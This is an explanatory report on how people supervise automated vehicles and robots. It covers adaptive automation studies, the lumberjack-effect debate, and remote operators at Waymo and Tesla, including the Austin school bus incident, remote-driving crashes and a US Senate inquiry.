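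Waiting can also help with a single robot, because the robot may solve the problem by itself, as Waymo says its cars usually do. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants who supervised a robot explained why they had stepped in. Novices relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping or making no progress. One experienced participant gave the robot time to explore and intervened only when it was navigating inefficiently. Another participant's rule was to give the robot a while to resolve the issue before stepping in.

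A fixed waiting time is easy to follow, but it is the same whether a shuttle is behind a bus at a stop or a parked van. A display could instead use records of similar situations to predict whether the shuttle will move soon. If 80% of shuttles that stop behind a bus move again within 30 seconds, the operator has good reason to wait that long. If only 10% of those behind a parked van do, the operator should start planning a detour at once. The forecast would fail when the software mistakes a broken-down bus for one at a stop, so the operator would still need to see the camera image.

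## Adjusting automation and displays to the operator's load

A display that suits an operator with little to do may show too much detail when requests surge. A shuttle operator with one request to answer has time to read the reasons for a detour, but with six waiting, the same operator needs either less detail or fewer requests. Adaptive automation adjusts to these changes in workload, while static automation follows a fixed plan. A display can also adapt by hiding details when the operator is busy and restoring them later.

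*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists triggers for an adaptive system: critical events, the operator's performance, physiological signals such as heart rate, models that predict the operator's state, and combinations of these. An event such as a blackout is a simple trigger, but it takes no account of how the operator is doing, so the system helps an operator who is coping well during a blackout but not one who is struggling when no such event has occurred.

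### One pass through the loop

Suppose that each request takes 15 seconds to answer and two arrive in an average minute, so the operator is busy 50% of the time. Software measures this share once a minute. When it exceeds 70%, shuttles make simple detours without sending a request, which halves the number of requests, and the screen shows only the shuttles still waiting for an answer.

A burst water main then closes several streets, and requests rise to five a minute. The operator can answer only four, so after a minute one request is waiting and the measured load is 100%. The software switches the help on, so only 2.5 requests a minute reach the operator, who clears the backlog in 40 seconds and is then busy about 63% of the time.

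One minute is a short time to measure, and a few extra requests can look like a surge. Averaging the load over ten minutes avoids most false starts but delays the help:

| | Average over 1 minute | Average over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Time from start of surge to help | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Requests waiting by then | 1 | 5 |
| Time needed to clear them | 40 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
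| Chance that an ordinary reading exceeds 70% | About 1 in 3 | About 1 in 30 |

The last row assumes that requests arrive at random. Switching too early sends shuttles on unchecked detours that the operator could have checked, while switching too late leaves vehicles in the queue.

The software can also switch the help on and off too often. With the help on, the operator's load is 63%, which is below the threshold. If the software then switched the help off, all five requests a minute would reach the operator again, and it would soon have to switch the help back on. A lower threshold for switching off, such as 50%, prevents this. The help stays on during the surge. Once requests return to two a minute, only one of them reaches the operator, so the load falls to 25% and the help switches off.

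Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which people needed about 15 seconds between switches to adjust. The study used a simple vigilance task, so an operator would probably need longer to find 12 shuttles on a rearranged screen.

The software can require the operator's approval before it makes a change, or announce the change and go ahead unless the operator objects. Requiring approval keeps the operator in charge, but adds a decision at the busiest moment. Chen and colleagues warn that choosing a level of automation can itself be demanding.

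### Missed changes as a trigger

Parasuraman and colleagues used the operator's performance as the trigger, in a simulation with one drone and one ground vehicle. In each five-minute mission, participants identified targets found by the drone, answered radio messages, and told the ground vehicle what to do each time it stopped. Eight times per mission, an icon on the map jumped to another position, and participants had to press the space bar if they noticed.

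The first experiment, with 16 people and no automation, tested whether missed changes were a useful sign of load. Participants noticed 35% of the changes that happened while they were working with the drone, but only 13% of those that happened when the ground vehicle had stopped and its status bar was flashing. The 35% is an average of 42% in the easier missions and 28% in the harder ones, which had twice as many drone targets. The low rate during stops matters for the design of fleet alerts, because a flashing marker for one vehicle may keep the operator from seeing a change in another.

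Another 16 people took part in the second experiment and worked under all three of these conditions:

- Manual: participants identified every target themselves.
- Static: halfway through the mission, software took over target identification.
- Adaptive: the software took over halfway only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes.

Someone who had noticed one change of the four therefore got help, and someone who had noticed two did not. Once on, the help stayed on until the end. These are the results after the halfway point, except for workload, which participants rated once for the whole mission:

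| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload (single rating, 0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Automation clearly improved operators' detection of map changes and their situation awareness, and it reduced their workload. Adaptive automation improved detection and workload more than static automation did, but the difference in situation awareness was not significant. Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that it is better to provide automation according to the operator's need.

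Their design gives little support for that conclusion, because participants in the adaptive condition nearly always got the same help at the same time as in the static one. In the high-load missions, everyone fell below the threshold. In the easier missions, the software stayed off only four times, so 60 of the 64 adaptive missions had the same automation as the static missions. Something else must explain most of the gap between 42.9% and 57.8%, but the experiment doesn't show what.

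A fairer test would give a second group help at the same moments as the first, regardless of how the second group was doing. If the first group still did better, the likely reason would be that its help was matched to each operator.

The experiment also provides little evidence about interventions. The closest thing to an intervention was a decision about a stopped ground vehicle. With automation, participants noticed more and found the work easier, but automation had no significant effect on how they handled that decision, including how quickly they helped the vehicle.

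A control room would also have trouble copying the trigger. The researchers knew when each icon had jumped because they had programmed the jumps. A shuttle company would have to either add artificial changes, which would give operators another task, or wait for enough real changes to judge performance. With only four changes, one lucky glance raises the score by 25 percentage points.

### RoboLeader and three levels of autonomy

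*The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) fixed the level of automation for each mission, which makes it easier to see what each increase adds. The study was an earlier use of RoboLeader, the route-planning agent from the convoy experiments on complacency. Thirty people each completed three missions of about 25 to 40 minutes, one at each level. They managed a convoy of a drone, an unmanned ground vehicle and their own vehicle, and watched camera feeds for armed people and vehicles.

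At the manual level, participants kept the vehicles the right distance apart and changed the route when a road was blocked or a threat appeared. At the semi-autonomous level, RoboLeader controlled the spacing. At the fully autonomous level, it also proposed new routes, which participants could accept or change. The simulation paused five times per mission so that participants could answer questions measuring their situation awareness.

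| | Manual | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False reports of a threat | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| NASA-TLX workload | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

The first step brought all of the improvement in threat detection, but the second reduced workload by almost eight more points. Wright and colleagues write that RoboLeader improved awareness, but the overall differences were not significant.

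RoboLeader's effects varied with participants' spatial ability, measured by a test of working out directions from an imagined position. In the manual mission, low scorers answered 57% of the awareness questions correctly, compared with 84% for high scorers. RoboLeader brought the low scorers close to the high scorers. It did not improve the high scorers' awareness, and they detected fewer threats at the fully autonomous level than at the semi-autonomous one. Wright and colleagues suspect that the most skilled operators disengaged when they had too little to do.

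This supports adapting automation to the operator as well as to the moment. A company could let experienced operators approve routes and have the software handle them alone for beginners. But the groups had only 15 people each, and the researchers didn't score how well participants chose routes, so they can't say whether either group made better interventions in the convoy itself.

### Measuring load from the body

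Physiological signals have an advantage over missed changes as a trigger, because the operator doesn't have to do anything extra. The software could switch on help when brain activity, heart rate or pupil size indicates a high load.

Chen and colleagues review three studies that adjusted automation to the operator's load. In one, a neural network combined several signals to determine when to help. People performed better with this help than without it, and better still when the software weighted the signals for each individual rather than for the group. None of the three studies showed an advantage over static automation. In another study, people whose task changed according to their own brain activity did no better than people whose task changed on a schedule unrelated to their brain activity, so the changes themselves may have helped, regardless of what triggered them.

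Wright and colleagues also recorded eye movements during the RoboLeader missions. Average pupil size was largest at the manual level and smallest at the fully autonomous one, which matches the workload ratings. But within each level, people with larger pupils did not report more workload (correlations were between −0.19 and 0.01). Blink rate didn't correlate with reported workload either.

Pupil size could help a designer compare two interfaces across a group, but it would be a poor way to identify an overloaded operator in a control room, because pupil size varies between people and changes with light. Comparing each operator with their own usual values would probably work better, as the neural network results suggest. The software would still need to distinguish overload from interest, since pupils also widen when something catches a person's attention.

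A system that estimates load well must also use that estimate to adjust the automation or display. *Attune*, the gaze tool tested on videos of two robots, could help a designer decide which views to enlarge or hide, but its test did not change the display in response to gaze.

### Routine performance and recovery from failure

An operator with less to do may not be ready to take over when the automation fails. Suppose dispatch software routes 12 shuttles around closed streets for two hours and then stops working. An operator who had left the detours to the software would have to find out which streets were closed and which shuttles were heading for them while all 12 waited, whereas one who had approved every detour would already have a rough idea.

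The average effect can still look excellent when a rare failure causes a long delay. If the software saves 25 seconds on each of 20 detours, the operator gains 500 seconds per shift. If it fails once every ten shifts and recovery takes six minutes longer, the loss averages only 36 seconds per shift. But those six minutes come all at once, and some shuttles may be standing in traffic. Neither Parasuraman and colleagues nor Wright and colleagues made the automation fail, so their results cover only the savings.

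Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the idea that such a trade-off is common. They call it the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when software takes over more stages of a task, from gathering information to carrying out an action, or gains authority at one stage.

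Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies by most of the same team. It ranked the degrees of automation within each study and calculated how closely the results followed that ranking. A positive correlation means that the measure tended to rise as automation increased:

| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 | 16 |
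| Performance after it failed and people took over | −0.34 | 9 |
| Reported workload | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

More automation was correlated with better routine performance and worse recovery from failures. The results for workload and awareness were weaker and varied across studies. The rankings reflected only which differences were statistically significant, so the correlations don't show how many seconds or errors a failure adds.

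Operators' recovery from failures seemed to suffer most when software went from analysing information to choosing actions. In studies that compared these two kinds of automation, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. However, judging by the published figures for the individual studies, only two of them tested recovery. The result is a reason to start by letting software sort a busy operator's requests rather than choose detours, but it doesn't prove that this is safer.

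Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, challenged the idea that more automation makes operators less aware and worse at handling failures. They considered the evidence for it weak outside simple laboratory tasks, and tested it with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Software helped crews test the plant's pressure relief system at three degrees of automation, with a manual version for comparison. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled it no worse, and their awareness scores were higher.

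Wickens and colleagues reply that this was the wrong kind of failure, because the valve broke but the software helping the crew kept working. Such software might well make a broken valve easier to handle. They also object that the study had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition. In the awareness test, operators had to say which readings were important, not what the readings were. Operators' ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did fit the trade-off.

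The first objection matters a great deal for a fleet. A shuttle with a flat tyre is like the broken valve, and more automation may help the operator deal with it. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a dispatch system that stops working or sends shuttles into a closed street. The simulator study therefore doesn't refute the effect, but it shows that predicting what more automation will do requires specifying the kind of failure.

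Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and they consider it an open question whether the findings apply there. In a response to the automation researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that such data can be used to predict performance in a complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. By 2024, researchers were also debating what should count as an automation failure. A fleet company can get a more useful answer by switching off its dispatch software in a simulator, without warning, and timing how long operators take to get every shuttle moving.

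Handing some work back to the operator may limit the harm. Chen and colleagues describe a 1996 aviation experiment in which some participants briefly returned to manual control in the middle of a 90-minute session. Afterwards, they monitored their instruments better than people who had used automation throughout. Performance improved whether a model of the task or the participant's own errors determined the switch.

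A shuttle company could try the same thing by having operators approve every detour for ten minutes during a quiet part of the shift. Doing this during a surge would bring back the requests that the automation was meant to remove.

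## Remote decisions in robotaxi services

In a laboratory, researchers create the problem and know the right answer, but evidence about operators in real services comes mostly from company statements, crash reports and investigations of single incidents. Such reports have involved remote operators at both Waymo and Tesla, which give them very different powers.

### Advice and direct control

A Waymo car usually sends its operator a question. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern, where the operator confirms which lane they close. Operators can also ask the car to use a particular lane or suggest a path, but the car may reject the advice. In a video mentioned in Waymo's letter to Markey, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

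Waymo has one tool that comes closer to remote driving. If a car stops in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained operator can move it forward onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that it had never used this tool outside training.

Tesla's operators can advise the car, change its route, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, and reboot its systems. If nothing else works, they may drive it. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that an operator can quickly move a badly placed car that would otherwise wait for a first responder or a Tesla employee. During the San Francisco blackout, city staff had to move stalled Waymo cars, which shows why a company might want this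 ability.

The two arrangements need different displays. An operator answering a question about cones needs a clear view of them and enough context to interpret them, while an operator driving a car out of an alley needs a continuous view of the car's surroundings, including the space beside each corner of the car. The safeguards also differ. A Waymo car can reject a path that would lead to a collision. Tesla lists limits on speed and acceleration, and checks on the connection and the car's condition, but doesn't say in its letter whether the car will brake for an obstacle while an operator is driving.

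### What the companies say their operators see

The companies describe their operators' screens only briefly:

| Company | What reaches the operator | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Live video from the exterior cameras, a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and a rewind function | Answer questions, suggest a lane or a path |
| Tesla | Video, audio and vehicle data; no description of the screen | Advise, change the route, nudge the car, drive it at up to 10 mph |
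| Zoox | What the car sees and hears, and what it intends to do | Assess the scene, suggest a path |
| Motional | Exterior cameras and sensors, an account of the situation, and the car's proposed plan | Approve the plan or suggest another |

Waymo's 3D picture could help an operator spot a mistake in the software, such as when the video shows a school bus but the 3D picture shows an ordinary truck. The rewind function lets an operator who has just "dropped in" see what led up to the request. It should be easier to use than the replay in the air defence experiment, because there is much less to search on a single street.

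Zoox and Motional show the operator the car's plan, which is level 1 in the SAT model of transparency. None of the companies' letters describes how the screen marks blind spots or how it shows the software's uncertainty. None reports a test of whether operators make better decisions with these screens than with simpler ones.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, illegally passed a school bus after an operator responded incorrectly to its query. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its first findings in March. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the incident happened at about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight.

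The bus was heading west on East Oltorf Street, which has two lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane and no central divider. It had stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The empty Waymo car was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

A Waymo car sent its operator in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before the operator answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

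The car had stopped as the law requires, then moved off after the operator replied. An operator's answer can therefore cause a car to leave a safe stop. Every company in the Senate inquiry said its software would ignore dangerous advice, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that this case casts doubt on that assurance.

The assurance that the car can overrule a remote operator is more believable for some mistakes than for others. If an operator suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can detect the cyclist with its own sensors. But when the car sends a request to confirm whether a school bus has active signals, its software may be unable to determine this reliably, so it has little basis for overruling the operator's answer. On East Oltorf Street, the car's path was clear, but the bus's lights and stop arms meant that children might be about to cross.

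A wrong "No" is more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it can send the car past children, while a wrong "Yes" only leaves the car waiting behind or opposite a parked bus for longer than necessary. If operators answered 1,000 questions about buses whose signals were on, and 1% of the answers were wrong, ten cars would drive past when they should have waited. If a second operator had to agree before any car moved off, and the two operators' errors were independent, one car would wrongly drive past in every 10,000 questions. The real benefit would be smaller because both operators would be looking at the same picture. The second answer would also take up another operator's time.

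The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and they don't include what the operator saw, how long the operator took or why the answer was wrong. Several explanations fit the published facts, and only some of them concern the display:

| Possible reason for the wrong answer | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| Passing cars or glare hid the lights and stop arms | A second camera angle, or a replay of the last few seconds |
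| The operator read the question too quickly | Separate questions about the bus and its signals |
| Other drivers were passing, so the operator assumed the signals were off | Training |
| The operator was in a hurry | More operators, or fewer requests |
| The operator pressed the wrong button | A confirmation step before the car moves |

The first of these is at least physically possible, because three of the cars passed between the Waymo car and the bus. But Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, warns against trying to identify the causes before the board has analyzed them.

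Markey asks in his report whether the operator held a US driving licence and whether the information from the car was out of date. Neither a missing licence nor outdated information seems the most likely explanation. According to the report, the Waymo operators without US licences are the ones overseas, and this operator was in Michigan. Waymo gives the median one-way delay to its US centres as about 150 milliseconds, which would hardly matter for a stationary bus, though the delay could have been much longer than usual at that moment.

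Waymo's cars had also been passing school buses because of a software fault. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cars that had stopped for a school bus in some circumstances set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm. Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars by mid-November 2025, two months before the case on East Oltorf Street. A remaining software fault might have made the car set off too early even if the operator had answered correctly, so it is harder to tell how much the operator's answer contributed.

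In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update was adequate, in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, but it doesn't report how many involved an answer from an operator.

In September 2026, the NTSB's page on the case still described the findings as preliminary. The board initially expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Koopman expected 12 to 24 months, so the final report may not appear until 2027 or later.

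We can't calculate an error rate from this case either. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, but didn't say how many of these encounters lead to a question for an operator. One wrong answer in 50 would be alarming, but one in 50,000 might be better than most drivers manage; five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning.

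A second NTSB investigation concerns a Waymo car that braked but hit a student who ran into the road in Santa Monica, California. The student reported minor injuries. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), an operator called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. The student had got up and walked to the east kerb, the nearer one for a northbound car. An operator moving a car after a collision therefore has to know where the injured person is, which a view of only the road ahead may not show.

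### Tesla's crashes during remote driving

Companies have to report crashes of their self-driving cars to NHTSA. Tesla asked the agency to keep its descriptions of what happened confidential until May 2026, when it released them. Two of the crashes turned out to have happened while a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* then identified a third, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* passes on Electrek's later count of five:

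| When and where | What the operator was doing | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Moving a car that wouldn't go forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Helping with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Getting out of a dead-end road | A tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | Driving between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
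| August 2026, Austin | Driving between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | 1 mph |

In the first two crashes, a safety monitor was in the car and had asked for help. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that neither car had passengers. The other three crashes caused only property damage.

All five cars hit something that wasn't moving, and Tesla described the stump in the Houston crash as "hidden". This fits known weaknesses of remote driving, such as blind spots and poor depth cues. Video delay is a less likely explanation for the slowest crashes. Tesla didn't give Markey any figures for its delay, but if it were 0.3 seconds, a car would travel 1.2 metres at 9 mph, enough to matter next to a barricade, and about 5 centimetres at 0.4 mph. An operator who hits a parked SUV at the lower speed has more likely misjudged the gap or been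 unable to see the corner of the car.

Lines on the video that mark the car's width and its path at the current steering angle might help remote operators avoid crashes. Tesla hasn't described its screen, so its operators may already have such lines. If so, five crashes happened despite them. If not, it's still unclear how many of those crashes the lines would have prevented.

Every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek points out, because companies file these reports only when there is a crash. If an operator gets a car out of an alley without touching anything, the intervention isn't in the data. Tesla doesn't publish the total number of interventions, and five crashes would be a rate of 10% if there were 50 interventions but 0.01% if there were 50,000.

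For the same reason, these cases don't show whether Waymo's arrangement is safer than Tesla's. The federal data has to include a Tesla operator scraping a dumpster, but a Waymo operator who wrongly releases a car may not appear in any record if nobody gets hurt. The bus in Austin had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. Koopman notes that reports come mainly from Austin because the school district has such cameras, while reports in Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car.

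The harm these decisions could have caused also differs from the damage recorded. Tesla's operators damaged property at or slightly above walking pace, while the Waymo car hit nothing but passed a bus that was loading students.

### What the Senate inquiry obtained

On 3 February 2026, Markey sent 14 questions about remote operators to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In their answers, the companies disclosed where their operators work, how they train and test them, and that Tesla allows its operators to drive the vehicles remotely. Only Waymo had operators abroad, with about half of its operators in the Philippines.

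Most companies also gave some figures for the delay in the connection:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
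| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Markey's report describes the differences as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Markey also acknowledges that no research has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. For an operator who answers questions, the connection delay is usually a small part of the wait. A delay of 150 milliseconds each way adds 0.3 seconds to an answer that takes several seconds to think about and enter. Tesla's missing figure matters more than any in the table because Tesla is the company whose operators drive the cars remotely.

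Besides how often operators intervene, which no company would disclose, Markey asked how often their input changes what the car does. He got no answer to that either. The companies' reasons varied:

- Tesla, like Waymo, cited trade secrets and competition. Waymo also saw a national security risk in disclosing details such as its procedures and the limits of its system.
- May Mobility argued that companies count in different ways, so the numbers would not be comparable and could mislead.
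- Nuro wrote that detailed answers could create security weaknesses and compromise privacy.
- Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies, and offered a private briefing.

Waymo also argues that the number of requests reveals little about its software, since a car may send one even when it could confidently go ahead. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but it doesn't apply to Markey's other question, about how often human input changes the car's plan.

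Missy Cummings, co-author of the study on waiting times and fan-out, suspects a different motive. According to Futurism, she told Wired that companies keep the figures quiet because they would show "how not-capable these systems really are". Outsiders can't tell whether she is right without the figures. Motional has released one statistic that suggests otherwise for its own cars. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, but Motional has not disclosed the total number of interactions.

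The companies' answers about incidents were also incomplete. Markey asked each company to describe any crash or near miss that an operator had contributed to. Waymo replied on 17 February, five weeks after the wrong answer in Austin, and withheld this information as confidential. Tesla replied on 26 March but skipped the question, although two of its operators had crashed cars by then. The public learned of these cases from the NTSB's findings and the unredacted crash reports. Motional answered that it had had no such event.

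### Rules for remote operators

Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States, and so no federal limit on response time or on how many requests an operator may handle. Zoox says it meets the training requirement in section 227.38(f) of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules. Its vehicles also operate under a federal exemption that expressly allows remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

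In 2023, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a voluntary guide to good practice that covers how operators should be trained and respond to a vehicle's requests. Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against this guide in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and, according to Waymo, confirmed that its practices follow the guide. Waymo doesn't mention any finding about how often its operators answer correctly.

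The NTSB's final report on the Austin case will include safety recommendations, possibly on remote assistance, but they won't be binding. Koopman notes that NHTSA has not responded satisfactorily to several of the board's earlier recommendations on automated vehicles.

### The missing figures

Judging how well remote operators work would take four figures that no robotaxi company has published in full:

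| Figure | What is public | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per trip or per mile | Waymo: the rate is falling | Without it, nobody can turn a count of errors into a rate |
| Share of correct answers | Nothing | The most direct measure of intervention quality |
| Response times | Waymo: "a matter of seconds" on average | An average hides the slowest answers, which leave cars standing in traffic |
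| Load per operator | Zoox monitors it; Waymo gives only its total staff on duty | It would show whether errors rise when operators are busy |

The companies probably have much of this already. Waymo judges its operators by how often they are correct and how long they take. Motional records how long its operators need to connect to a car and resolve a request. Tesla's team leads check whether operators took the right action in a random sample of cases. So someone at each company already decides, for at least some requests, what the operator should have done.

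A company could use the same records to test whether a display helps. Waymo trains its operators with playback of real recorded events, so it could show them recordings of stopped buses, some with active signals and some without. Half of the operators, chosen at random, would see the usual screen, and the other half would see a version that enlarges the bus and replays the last five seconds. The company could then compare the two groups' wrong answers, response times and workload.

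Such a test would have to be large, because errors are presumably rare. If operators answer 1% of questions wrongly with the usual screen and the other screen halves that rate, the company would need about 4,700 answers with each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than most of the laboratory experiments collected, but it may be feasible for a service with more than 400,000 trips a week. However, operators who expect a school bus in every recording will probably look for the stop arms more carefully than operators who see one after an hour of answering questions about traffic cones.
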